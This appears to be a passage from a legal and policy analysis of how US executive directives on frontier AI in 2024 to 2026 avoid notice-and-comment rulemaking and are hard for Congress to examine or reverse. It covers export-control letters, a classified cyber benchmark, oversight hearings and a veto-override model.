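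Elon Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke its word, but added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while demands for regulation grow. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) took its title from one reaction to the "self-policing" deal.

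### Codifying the terms later

Defenders answer the complaint about participation by saying that the public can have its say when Congress turns the accord into law. The signers left room for this by writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described the accord as a start. If it is a trial run, a closed drafting process does little harm, because legislators can learn from the results, hold hearings and change the terms.

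The previous pact's record is not encouraging. In July 2023 the companies that made voluntary commitments to Biden said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law. The 2023 companies at least wrote as if regulation would come, while the 2026 signers wrote only that it "may make sense".

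Much therefore depends on whether the accord adds to a future law or replaces it. A president signed the companies' promise of better internal checks and offered it as the government's response to public alarm. If the companies had only made the promise themselves, which they are free to do without asking anyone, the public would have little to complain about. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord formalized self-regulation as Washington's answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Sacks claimed that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

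Johnson's remarks that day also point towards replacement. A House task force with 12 members from each party had spent most of 2024 on AI policy, consulted more than 100 experts and published a long report that December. Duball reports that Johnson told reporters the report's principles and legislative proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus was "elusive". Johnson did not propose that members of both parties question outside witnesses again, though he may be right that the 2024 report is out of date.

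## How directives escape notice and comment

When a federal agency writes a rule that binds the public, it must normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Congress wrote exceptions into the act, and judges and later Congresses have added others. Nearly every directive on frontier AI has fallen under one of these exceptions or outside the act, usually lawfully.

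### What the procedure gives the public

OpenJurist's *5 U.S.C. § 553* reproduces the statute that sets out the notice-and-comment procedure. An agency starts by publishing a notice in the Federal Register that cites its legal authority and describes the proposed rule, or at least the issues involved. This warns companies that would have to obey the rule and lets anyone who doubts the agency's power check the statute it relies on.

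Any interested person may then send "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider them and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose with the final version. Judges have read this requirement as a duty to answer significant objections. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to cut air pollution from 23 states because the agency had not properly answered commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. Most rules cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, and agencies must normally follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule.

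The notice, the comments and the agency's answers become part of the record that a judge reads to decide whether the agency acted arbitrarily. A judge can also use such a record to detect when an agency has given a false reason for its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court compared the commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census with his department's documents and concluded that the reason was contrived.

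Notice and comment also has a political benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites Justice Clarence Thomas for the idea that comment offers a "surrogate political process" when unelected officials make rules. The process also warns companies about what they must do next month and lets people tell officials that they have misunderstood how a model works. A president could argue that he needs no surrogate because voters elected him, but an election doesn't serve these other purposes.

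### The president is not an "agency"

Section 553 applies only to agencies, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. Massachusetts had sued under the APA after the commerce secretary's method of counting overseas military personnel cost it a House seat, which went to Washington State. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the secretary's count was not a final decision, since the president still had to send the figures to Congress, and that the act did not cover the president's own role. The APA defines an agency as each "authority" of the government and exempts Congress and the courts by name, but does not mention the president. O'Connor thought Congress would have to say expressly that the act applied to him.

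The Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), after Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They argued that officials had violated the procedures in the law on closing military bases. The Court held that the president had made the final decision, that the APA did not cover him, and that judges could not review how he used the discretion the statute gave him.

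In *Constraining the Statutory President*, the law professor Kathryn Kovacs criticizes the president's exemption from notice and comment when his power comes purely from a statute. When Congress gives a power to an agency head, the agency head must take comments and give reasons before using it to bind the public, but the president can use the same power without doing either.

All the executive orders and security memoranda on AI escape notice and comment in this way. But the exemption covers only what the president does himself. When Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule because it is an agency.

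People harmed by an order can still sue the officials who carry it out. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down an order by President Clinton that penalized federal contractors for permanently replacing strikers. The companies that defeated Trump's tariffs in 2026 also won without relying on the APA. In such cases judges ask whether the president had the power he claimed, but they don't ask whether he looked at the evidence or answered his critics, which they would ask of an agency under the APA.

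### Defense, diplomacy and contracts

Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function" or agency management, personnel, grants or contracts. The officials who carry out NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, can rely on several of these exceptions because they are buying software for the armed forces and writing instructions for their own staff.

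The exception for contracts matters most to AI companies, because the government can set terms for a whole industry by setting terms for the companies it buys from. A separate procurement statute still requires agencies to take comments on most purchasing rules that significantly affect contractors, but it does not cover terms that officials negotiate with one vendor.

The foreign affairs exception is narrower than it sounds. When Congress passed the APA, a House committee warned that the exception should cover only matters in which public rulemaking would clearly have bad international consequences, not everything that reaches beyond the nation's borders. Some courts still apply that test. A rule that sorts foreign countries into tiers for access to American AI chips would have a fair chance of passing it.

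### Guidance and policy statements

Agencies may also skip notice and comment when they issue interpretations of existing law or general statements of policy, which in theory do not bind the public. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement, which requires no public comment, explaining when federal law overrides certain state AI laws. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models, but that commission would have to take public comment before adopting a binding rule.

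Companies often follow guidance even when it isn't legally binding, especially if the agency that wrote it can also fine them. On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips and on the possible consequences for companies that let American chips train Chinese models, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It would be risky for an exporter to treat that guidance as optional. Courts can normally set aside guidance that an agency treats as binding, but they do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, and most export-control decisions are exempt from it.

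### Good cause, and how often agencies use it

An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds for "good cause" that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must state the finding and its reasons in the rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that judges read the exception narrowly. A threat to public safety can qualify, but only if the agency documents it in its record.

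Agencies that claim good cause often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but invites comments for a later revision. Agencies often never make that revision. An analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that they did not replace 69% of their interim final rules under Obama and 82% in Trump's first term. In 1983 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, cautioned agencies against assuming that comment after a rule is issued is an adequate substitute for comment beforehand.

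The limits on the good cause exception may be weakening. In April 2025, Trump directed agency heads to claim good cause when they repeal rules they consider unlawful. ACUS's *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024) warns about *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), in which the Supreme Court suggested that an interim final rule might satisfy the APA even without good cause. If that is right, agencies could issue any rule first and take comments later.

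Ordinary rulemaking also often skips prior notice, which matters when comparing it with AI directives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, studied a sample of 1,338 rules from 2003 to 2010. Its report, *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), estimates that agencies gave no prior notice for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules. Major rules are typically those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules issued without notice. In 1997, agencies had issued 18% of major rules without notice, though there were only 61 major rules that year.

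Skipping public comment is therefore less unusual than critics sometimes imply. But two facts in the study make the comparison less favorable to AI directives. Congress was often partly responsible for the lack of comment. For 84 of the 123 major rules that GAO examined closely, the agency described a statute that allowed or required it to skip notice, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for comment. The agencies also published all of these rules.

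### Promises in place of rules

The September 2026 accord needed no exception to notice and comment because a company's promise is not a rule. No agency prescribed anything, so there was no rule to propose and no final agency action for a court to review. The same is true of the agreements under which CAISI tests models before release.

An agreement is harder to defend as voluntary when the government has just used its power against the company, as with the commitments Anthropic made before Commerce lifted the June restrictions. To impose the same duties on every developer, Commerce would have needed a statute authorizing them and, unless that statute provided otherwise, a comment period. A court could still review a later penalty, such as a canceled contract, but a company that depends on licenses has good reason not to sue.

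### The exemption for export controls

The broadest exemption is in the Export Control Reform Act, which excludes most decisions made under it from the APA's procedural rules and judicial review provisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Commerce therefore did not need good cause or a foreign affairs argument for the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It might also have argued that an order to one company is a decision in a single case, not a rule.

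The main reason for the exemption is practical. If BIS announced that it was thinking of restricting a machine, foreign buyers would stock up during the comment period. Similarly, a rival could spend those weeks copying a model that people use online by distillation.

Congress used to soften the exemption. In the previous export law's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section of the U.S. Code, it stated its intent that BIS issue controls in draft where practicable, with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment" before they took effect. Congress omitted that statement from section 4821 but kept a duty to notify one committee in each chamber, with reasons, before amending the export regulations. That duty does not cover a letter to one company, because such a letter does not amend the regulations.

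Congress did require public comment elsewhere in the act, in the process for identifying emerging technologies under section 4817, but that requirement is hard to enforce. A company that thinks Commerce skipped this step cannot bring an ordinary APA claim, so it has to argue that officials acted wholly outside their legal powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such claims rarely succeed and generally require showing that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition.

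Companies still have some other remedies. Judges will hear claims that an export control violates the Constitution, for example by punishing a company for its speech, unless Congress has clearly barred such claims. A company that Commerce tries to fine is also entitled to a hearing on the record, but to get one it must first disobey the order and risk the penalty.

### Three Commerce Department actions compared

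Between September 2024 and June 2026, BIS and its parent department used three quite different procedures for frontier AI.

| | Reporting rule | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Proposed rule | Interim final rule | Is-informed letter |
| Government published it | September 11, 2024 | January 15, 2025 | Never; Bloomberg did on June 16, 2026 |
| Comments due | October 11, 2024 | May 15, 2025 | No comment period |
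| In legal effect | Never | January 13, 2025 | June 12, 2026 |
| Companies had to comply | Never | May 15, 2025, for most provisions | Immediately |
| Fate | Lapsed after Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 | Unenforced since May 13, 2025, but still on the books a year later | Lifted June 30, 2026 |

The reporting rule came closest to ordinary notice and comment. It was based on the Defense Production Act, which replaces most of the APA's requirements with its own but still calls for at least 30 days of comment on regulations. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any very large training run that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer its questions about security and test results. BIS estimated that compliance would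 take 5,000 hours a year across all companies.

BIS asked for public comment on the reporting schedule, the storage of sensitive data, and the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power to decide who must report (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The objection was serious, since a smaller model can also be dangerous. But BIS noted that Biden's order dictated much of what companies had to report. The president had already decided to create the reporting program, so commenters could only influence how it worked.

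BIS also started collecting information without waiting for comments. On January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. The comment procedure delayed a permanent reporting system, but the government could still find out what the leading developers were doing.

The AI Diffusion Rule was a compromise between speed and consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. It put the rule into legal effect a week before Biden left office but gave most companies four months to comply. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) explained that companies needed the time to study the rule and comment on it. By mid-May, BIS had received 67 comments (BIS, 2025).

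Two days before comments and compliance were due, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Undersecretary Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it, and BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. But Commerce later conceded that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rulemaking, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), which also notes that the web version of the press release called the rescission "announced" while the PDF called it "initiated". BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13 without a public explanation, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

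This left exporters unsure which rules applied. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told an advisory committee in June 2025 what BIS should do: "Either fix it or don't", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She said she would advise companies to follow the published rules. Rozenshtein, a specialist in this area of law, wrote a year later that Trump had rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office.

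Commerce cannot blame comment procedures for this confusion, because Section 4821 would have let it repeal the rule without taking comments, by notifying the two committees and publishing a short notice in the Federal Register. Instead, it announced a new policy by press release without repealing the rule. Commerce argued that it was merely describing how it would use its enforcement discretion, which courts usually decline to review. But GAO concluded in May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was itself a "rule", as the APA defines the term, because it applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered and suspended their duties.

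The letter to Anthropic was the fastest of the three and left the smallest public record. Just Security notes that is-informed letters often precede broader public restrictions, with the private order serving as a stopgap while BIS writes a rule. Commerce lifted this one after 18 days. Acting quickly would not have made the policy last longer. BIS rushed out the Diffusion Rule and took its time over the reporting rule, and the next administration had abandoned both by mid-May 2025.

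### Delay and repeat players

Many administrative lawyers would welcome less notice and comment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit for fine-particle pollution. The agency processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page introduction where the APA requires a "concise general statement". Caputo blames accumulated requirements and lawsuits for making government slower and harder to understand. The 16 rules in a 2009 GAO study took about four years on average. Google DeepMind released four frontier models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, so a rule that took four years could cover products that nobody uses any more.

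The people who comment are also not very representative of the public. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Large numbers of comments can also mislead. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal internet rule were fake.

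These are good reasons to simplify the procedure, but the record on frontier AI is a weaker reason to abandon it. Biden's reporting order lasted 448 days, of which the comment period took 30. BIS needed 317 days to publish a proposal, and it had still not finished the rule 101 days after comments closed. BIS probably spent some of that time preparing for objections, which is a drawback of the procedure. But it was also writing a new program for at most 15 companies, on a subject it had little experience with, and much of that work would have been necessary anyway.

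Private bargaining also favors repeat players, usually more than public comment does. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 air pollution rules in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) and found that, before the agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Comment periods gave the other groups a draft to criticize and a right to a response, though they did not remove the imbalance. Critics of the September accord had neither until after the companies signed.

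Some evidence also suggests that comments improve rules. GAO found that when agencies responded to comments on major rules they had issued without notice, they often improved the rules. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of the 123 such rules that GAO studied closely, but never followed up on 26 of those 77. In one case, 4,627 people commented on an agency's definition of a pre-existing condition under the Affordable Care Act, and the agency had not published a response.

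### Reasons and a record

An emergency can most easily justify skipping advance warning and the chance to object. The case for skipping written reasons is much weaker, because officials can publish a summary within days and keep the dangerous details secret. Although Caputo criticizes procedure, he defends records and reason-giving. He distinguishes between knowing which official is responsible for a decision and understanding the evidence and assumptions behind it. A presidential signature shows the public who is responsible for a directive, but not the reasons for it.

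Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the June letter leaves open whether Commerce would restrict a model only if it gives adversaries abilities they cannot already get elsewhere, or would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival models have it too. A published rule would probably have had to settle this question. Anthropic's defense that other public models could find the same flaws is strong under the narrower test but nearly irrelevant under the broader one.

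Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks both tests are defensible because the narrower one avoids burdening American companies for no benefit, while the broader one accounts for the fact that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. He accepts that policy on a fast-moving technology often begins with individual decisions because rulemaking is too slow. But such decisions become precedents, and enough precedents work like a rule that nobody proposed. CAISI already tests what frontier models can do, but the government has not published a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. A developer preparing its next release therefore cannot know whether matching its competitors' abilities will protect it from a similar letter.

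## What Congress can find out and undo

Without a published standard, members of Congress, like developers, cannot easily tell whether officials restricted the most dangerous model or just the one that somebody complained about. To hold a president accountable for a directive, members have to find out what he and his officials did and be able to reverse it. Congress is better equipped to find out what they did than to reverse it, although Trump's June 2026 order on AI security makes even finding out harder.

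### What Trump ordered on June 2

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed after canceling an earlier version in May, is mostly about cyber defense. He gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and willing companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Frontier models come up in section 3. As the text in the Federal Register shows, Trump gave three bodies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a system for examining them. The three were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian ones. The system has two components:

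- **A classified benchmark.** Officials test how good a model is at cyber operations and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with them to choose those partners.

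Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or government approval before a company releases a model.

Much depends on the threshold for coverage, which Trump left to the agencies. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or specify which organizations should do the technical work and with what resources. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

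The agencies finished the framework on time, but on the day they first briefed companies, the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. Any company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a program whose terms it had not read.

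### Secret tests and unpublished reports

Two weeks after the order, Merve Hickok, who runs an AI policy advocacy group, made the main democratic objection to it in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). She complained that officials need not send Congress even an unclassified summary of their results, that the order gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role, and that freedom-of-information requests would not reach the test criteria or results. She compared this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts and journalists can eventually examine the records.

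Hickok is right that the order contains no duty to report to Congress, classified or not. But Congress does not need the order to get access. A committee can ask GAO to audit a program even if the president did not mention GAO when he created it, although intelligence agencies have often resisted such audits. Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance, and the National Security Act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. It is debatable whether testing an American company's product is an intelligence activity. If it is, a few dozen legislators should learn the results, but they cannot repeat them to voters or to most of their colleagues.

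The security case for a secret benchmark is good, and Hickok states it herself. An adversary who could read the tests might work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer might also train a model to score just under a published threshold. Confidentiality probably also makes companies more willing to take part, since they are handing over unreleased products.

These reasons apply to the test questions and to details of what a model can break into, but much less to how many models the government tested, how many were over the threshold, how long the reviews took, or which companies got early access as trusted partners. Officials could give Congress those figures openly every few months without helping hackers. Legislators could then notice if, for example, reviews of one company's models always took the full 30 days and reviews of a rival's took three.

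On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the story relied on unnamed sources. Publication had never been guaranteed, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier agreements to give the government access to their models did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service. But CAISI had chosen to publish some of its work, and a pause would leave legislators outside the intelligence committees with less information about the models.

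Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, also objected. On June 30 he wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) gives the full letter. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, and that adversaries might steal American technology or use malicious prompts and poisoned data to disrupt American infrastructure. His argument was more about competition than democracy. CAISI had publicly exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them, and its open findings helped other researchers. A secrecy rule broad enough to cover those reports would also hide evidence that supports the administration's own policy.

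### Questions about the June letter

Members of Congress first formally asked about Commerce's order to Anthropic in a letter on June 18, six days after Lutnick sent the order. Two California Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, signed the letter. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the government had still given no official explanation.

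The four asked twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. Besides the legal questions, they asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction, who in the administration would decide, and whether any other developer had received a similar letter. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary, so classification alone was not a reason to withhold them.

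Officials have no general legal duty to answer such letters. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members, including a committee's senior minority-party member, have no power to conduct oversight unless their chamber has given it to them. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party controls that decision. Writing about a Democratic attempt to question AI executives, The Next Web noted that a hearing needed a Republican chair's agreement. In the summer of 2026 most of the people with sharp questions for Commerce could only write to it. On July 29 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick and Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler requesting information about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).

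Some uses of the power leave no document for Congress to request. According to Duncan, officials had considered export controls before the June letter because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to its Mythos model. Anthropic withdrew the access, apparently in response to the threat alone, and the administration dropped the idea. The public knows about this only because someone told a reporter.

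### Kessler before the House Foreign Affairs Committee

Members had a chance to question an official in person on July 14, two weeks after Commerce had lifted the restriction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had called Kessler to discuss his budget. In his prepared remarks, he did not mention Anthropic but asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and 669 positions, up from 299 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

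Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked Kessler what had prompted the letter and whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that this work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said BIS does not "necessarily" follow the same process for an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement.

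Kessler's answer only partly addressed the legal issue. He described the review of license applications, but the four House members had asked about the interagency process that 50 U.S.C. § 4817 requires for identifying emerging technologies. Even if BIS can write to a company without involving the State Department, it may have needed the department's help to decide that Fable 5 was a technology it could control.

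Interagency review also has a practical purpose, because officials in other departments are nearly the only people who could object to a secret letter before it takes effect. The State Department, for example, might have asked how a ban covering every foreign national would affect relations with Canada or Britain.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic for cooperating and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. This did not contradict the order, because Trump's disclaimer concerns only what section 3 authorizes, and Commerce's licensing power comes from a statute. But a developer that hears an export official link that power to the framework has to treat a refusal as risky,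 so the framework looks less voluntary than its text suggests.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies rather than open rules that apply equally to everyone. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that when Kessler was asked whether public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models would follow, he said "I think that's going to happen". But when Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

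The hearing gave legislators an on-the-record admission about interagency review, a warning that BIS might use the power again, and a prediction of public rules that they can later hold the administration to. It also brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1. Legislators did not get the technical evidence against Fable 5 or a clear account of the White House's part in the decision. A member normally has five minutes for questions, and a witness can use up much of that time by saying that another office did the analysis.

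Members of the president's own party also have trouble getting results. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen sent in October 2025 about risky sectors such as chip-making equipment and undersea cables. S&P Global reported that BIS had not put a company on its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008.

### Why reversing a directive takes two-thirds

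Even if members of Congress discover what a president did and most of them dislike it, they can usually undo it only by passing a law. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same bill and send it to the president, who can veto it. To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president will rarely sign a bill that cancels his own policy, so in practice he can keep a directive as long as 34 senators support him.

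Congress once had an easier method, the "legislative veto", which it wrote into many statutes from the 1930s onward. These statutes gave the president or an agency a power but let one or both chambers cancel particular uses of it by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had used a power from Congress to spare Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, from deportation, and the House of Representatives voted to cancel that decision. The Court held that the House was in effect making law, which required the Senate's agreement and a chance for the president to veto. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that nearly 200 statutes had such provisions. He thought Congress would now have to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over power without keeping any control of it.

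The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's approval. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the act in 1985 so that ending an emergency takes a resolution the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto. Congress was able to end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023 because Biden signed the resolution.

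The act still lets members force a vote that their leaders would rather avoid, but a majority can block such votes in its own chamber. In March 2025 House Republicans declared that the remaining days of that year's session would not count under the act for the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The act would matter for frontier AI mainly if a president relied on emergency economic powers. Neither Biden's reporting requirement nor Lutnick's letter needed a declared emergency.

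The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel agency rules. The Senate can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, and 41 senators cannot block it with a filibuster as they can most bills. If the resolution becomes law, the agency may not issue the rule again in "substantially the same form" unless Congress authorizes it. But as Stevenson explains in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, the president can veto the resolution, and the act does not apply directly to presidential actions. Most successful uses have come soon after a new president took office and signed resolutions against his predecessor's rules.

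Few AI directives fall under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. Executive orders come from the president rather than an agency, and an accord is not a rule. The act also excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, so it probably does not cover a letter to one company. It does cover general guidance, even if the agency never asked for comments on it. In May 2026, GAO decided that Commerce's policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which allowed Congress to vote under the act to overturn the policy. Trump could still have vetoed that resolution.

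### The power to withhold money

Appropriations expire, so a program loses its funding if Congress does nothing, whereas an executive order continues. The president therefore needs Congress's agreement to spend, and members can attach conditions to it. In January 2009, Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year. Congress then barred the use of public money to move its prisoners to the United States. Obama signed the bills containing this ban because they also funded the military, and the prison was still open when he left office.

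Congress has some budgetary leverage over frontier AI. Trump ordered the new cyber clearinghouse without new funding, and the Treasury's 2027 budget made no specific request for it, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Members could refuse to fund the clearinghouse until the NSA sent them a summary of its test results. They could also make BIS's budget increase conditional on the bureau reporting every is-informed letter about an AI model to its oversight committees.

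This leverage is weakest against the directives that cost the least. The government spent almost nothing to write a letter to Anthropic or to host the lunch at which executives signed the September accord. Cutting the budget of BIS would also weaken controls on chips for China, which many of the angriest members want enforced more strictly. The president can also veto a spending bill over a condition he dislikes, and both sides may then have to explain a government shutdown.

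### A worked example

Two political scientists worked out how much a president gains from the override rule. Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that what Congress can pass depends on the few legislators whose votes decide whether a bill gets the majorities it needs. William Howell applied this idea in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) to presidents who set policy first and leave Congress to respond.

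Suppose that policies on frontier models lie on a line from 0 to 10, where a higher number means tighter government control over who may use them. The old policy is at 2, the median senator wants 4, and the president wants 9. The deciding vote on overriding a veto belongs to the 67th senator, counting up from the one who wants the least control, and that senator wants 6. Everyone prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position. For simplicity, this example ignores the House and the filibuster.

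If the president asks for a statute, the Senate will pass a bill at the median, 4, because a majority would vote to amend any other bill towards it. The president prefers 9, but 4 is closer to that than the old policy at 2, so he signs. Threatening a veto wouldn't help him, because everyone can see that a veto would leave him with 2.

Now suppose the president issues a directive at 6. Most senators prefer 4 and pass a bill to restore it. He vetoes the bill. The senator at 6 already has the policy she wants, so she votes against the override, along with the 33 senators who want more control than she does. The override fails by one vote, and the policy stays at 6.

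The president cannot simply set the policy at 9. With the policy at 7, the deciding senator would accept any bill above 5 and would be indifferent to a bill at 5. If she votes for a bill when she is indifferent, the Senate can override his veto and move the policy to 5.

| President's directive | Senate's best response | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass a bill at 4, which he signs | 4 |
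| 6 | None, because his veto holds | 6 |
| 7 | Override his veto with a bill at 5 | 5 |
| 8 or 9 | Override his veto with a bill at 4 | 4 |

By acting first and stopping at 6, the president gets two points more than the Senate would have given him. He can do this without public support and without persuading any senators.

The example assumes that the president has legal power to put the policy where he likes, that officials carry it out, and that no court strikes it down. If a court did, the policy would go back to 2. The example also assumes that passing a bill takes Congress no time or effort, that senators care only about the policy and not about party loyalty or how he made it, and that a single line can represent the dispute. Most of these simplifications understate the president's advantage. For example, senators of his own party often sustain a veto out of loyalty. The filibuster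 would make a statute harder to pass but would not help anyone reverse a directive, since an override already takes more than 60 votes.

Secrecy adds to the president's advantage. Senators in the example know the policy is at 6. If the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, most senators do not know where the policy is and can hardly organize 67 votes to move it.

Trump issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on them. Congress could cancel the order by passing a law, but Trump could veto that law, so opponents would need two-thirds of each chamber to defend a position that had already won almost every vote in the Senate. The veto has the same effect whether a president wants less AI regulation than many legislators do, as Trump usually does, or more.

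### Investigations and public anger

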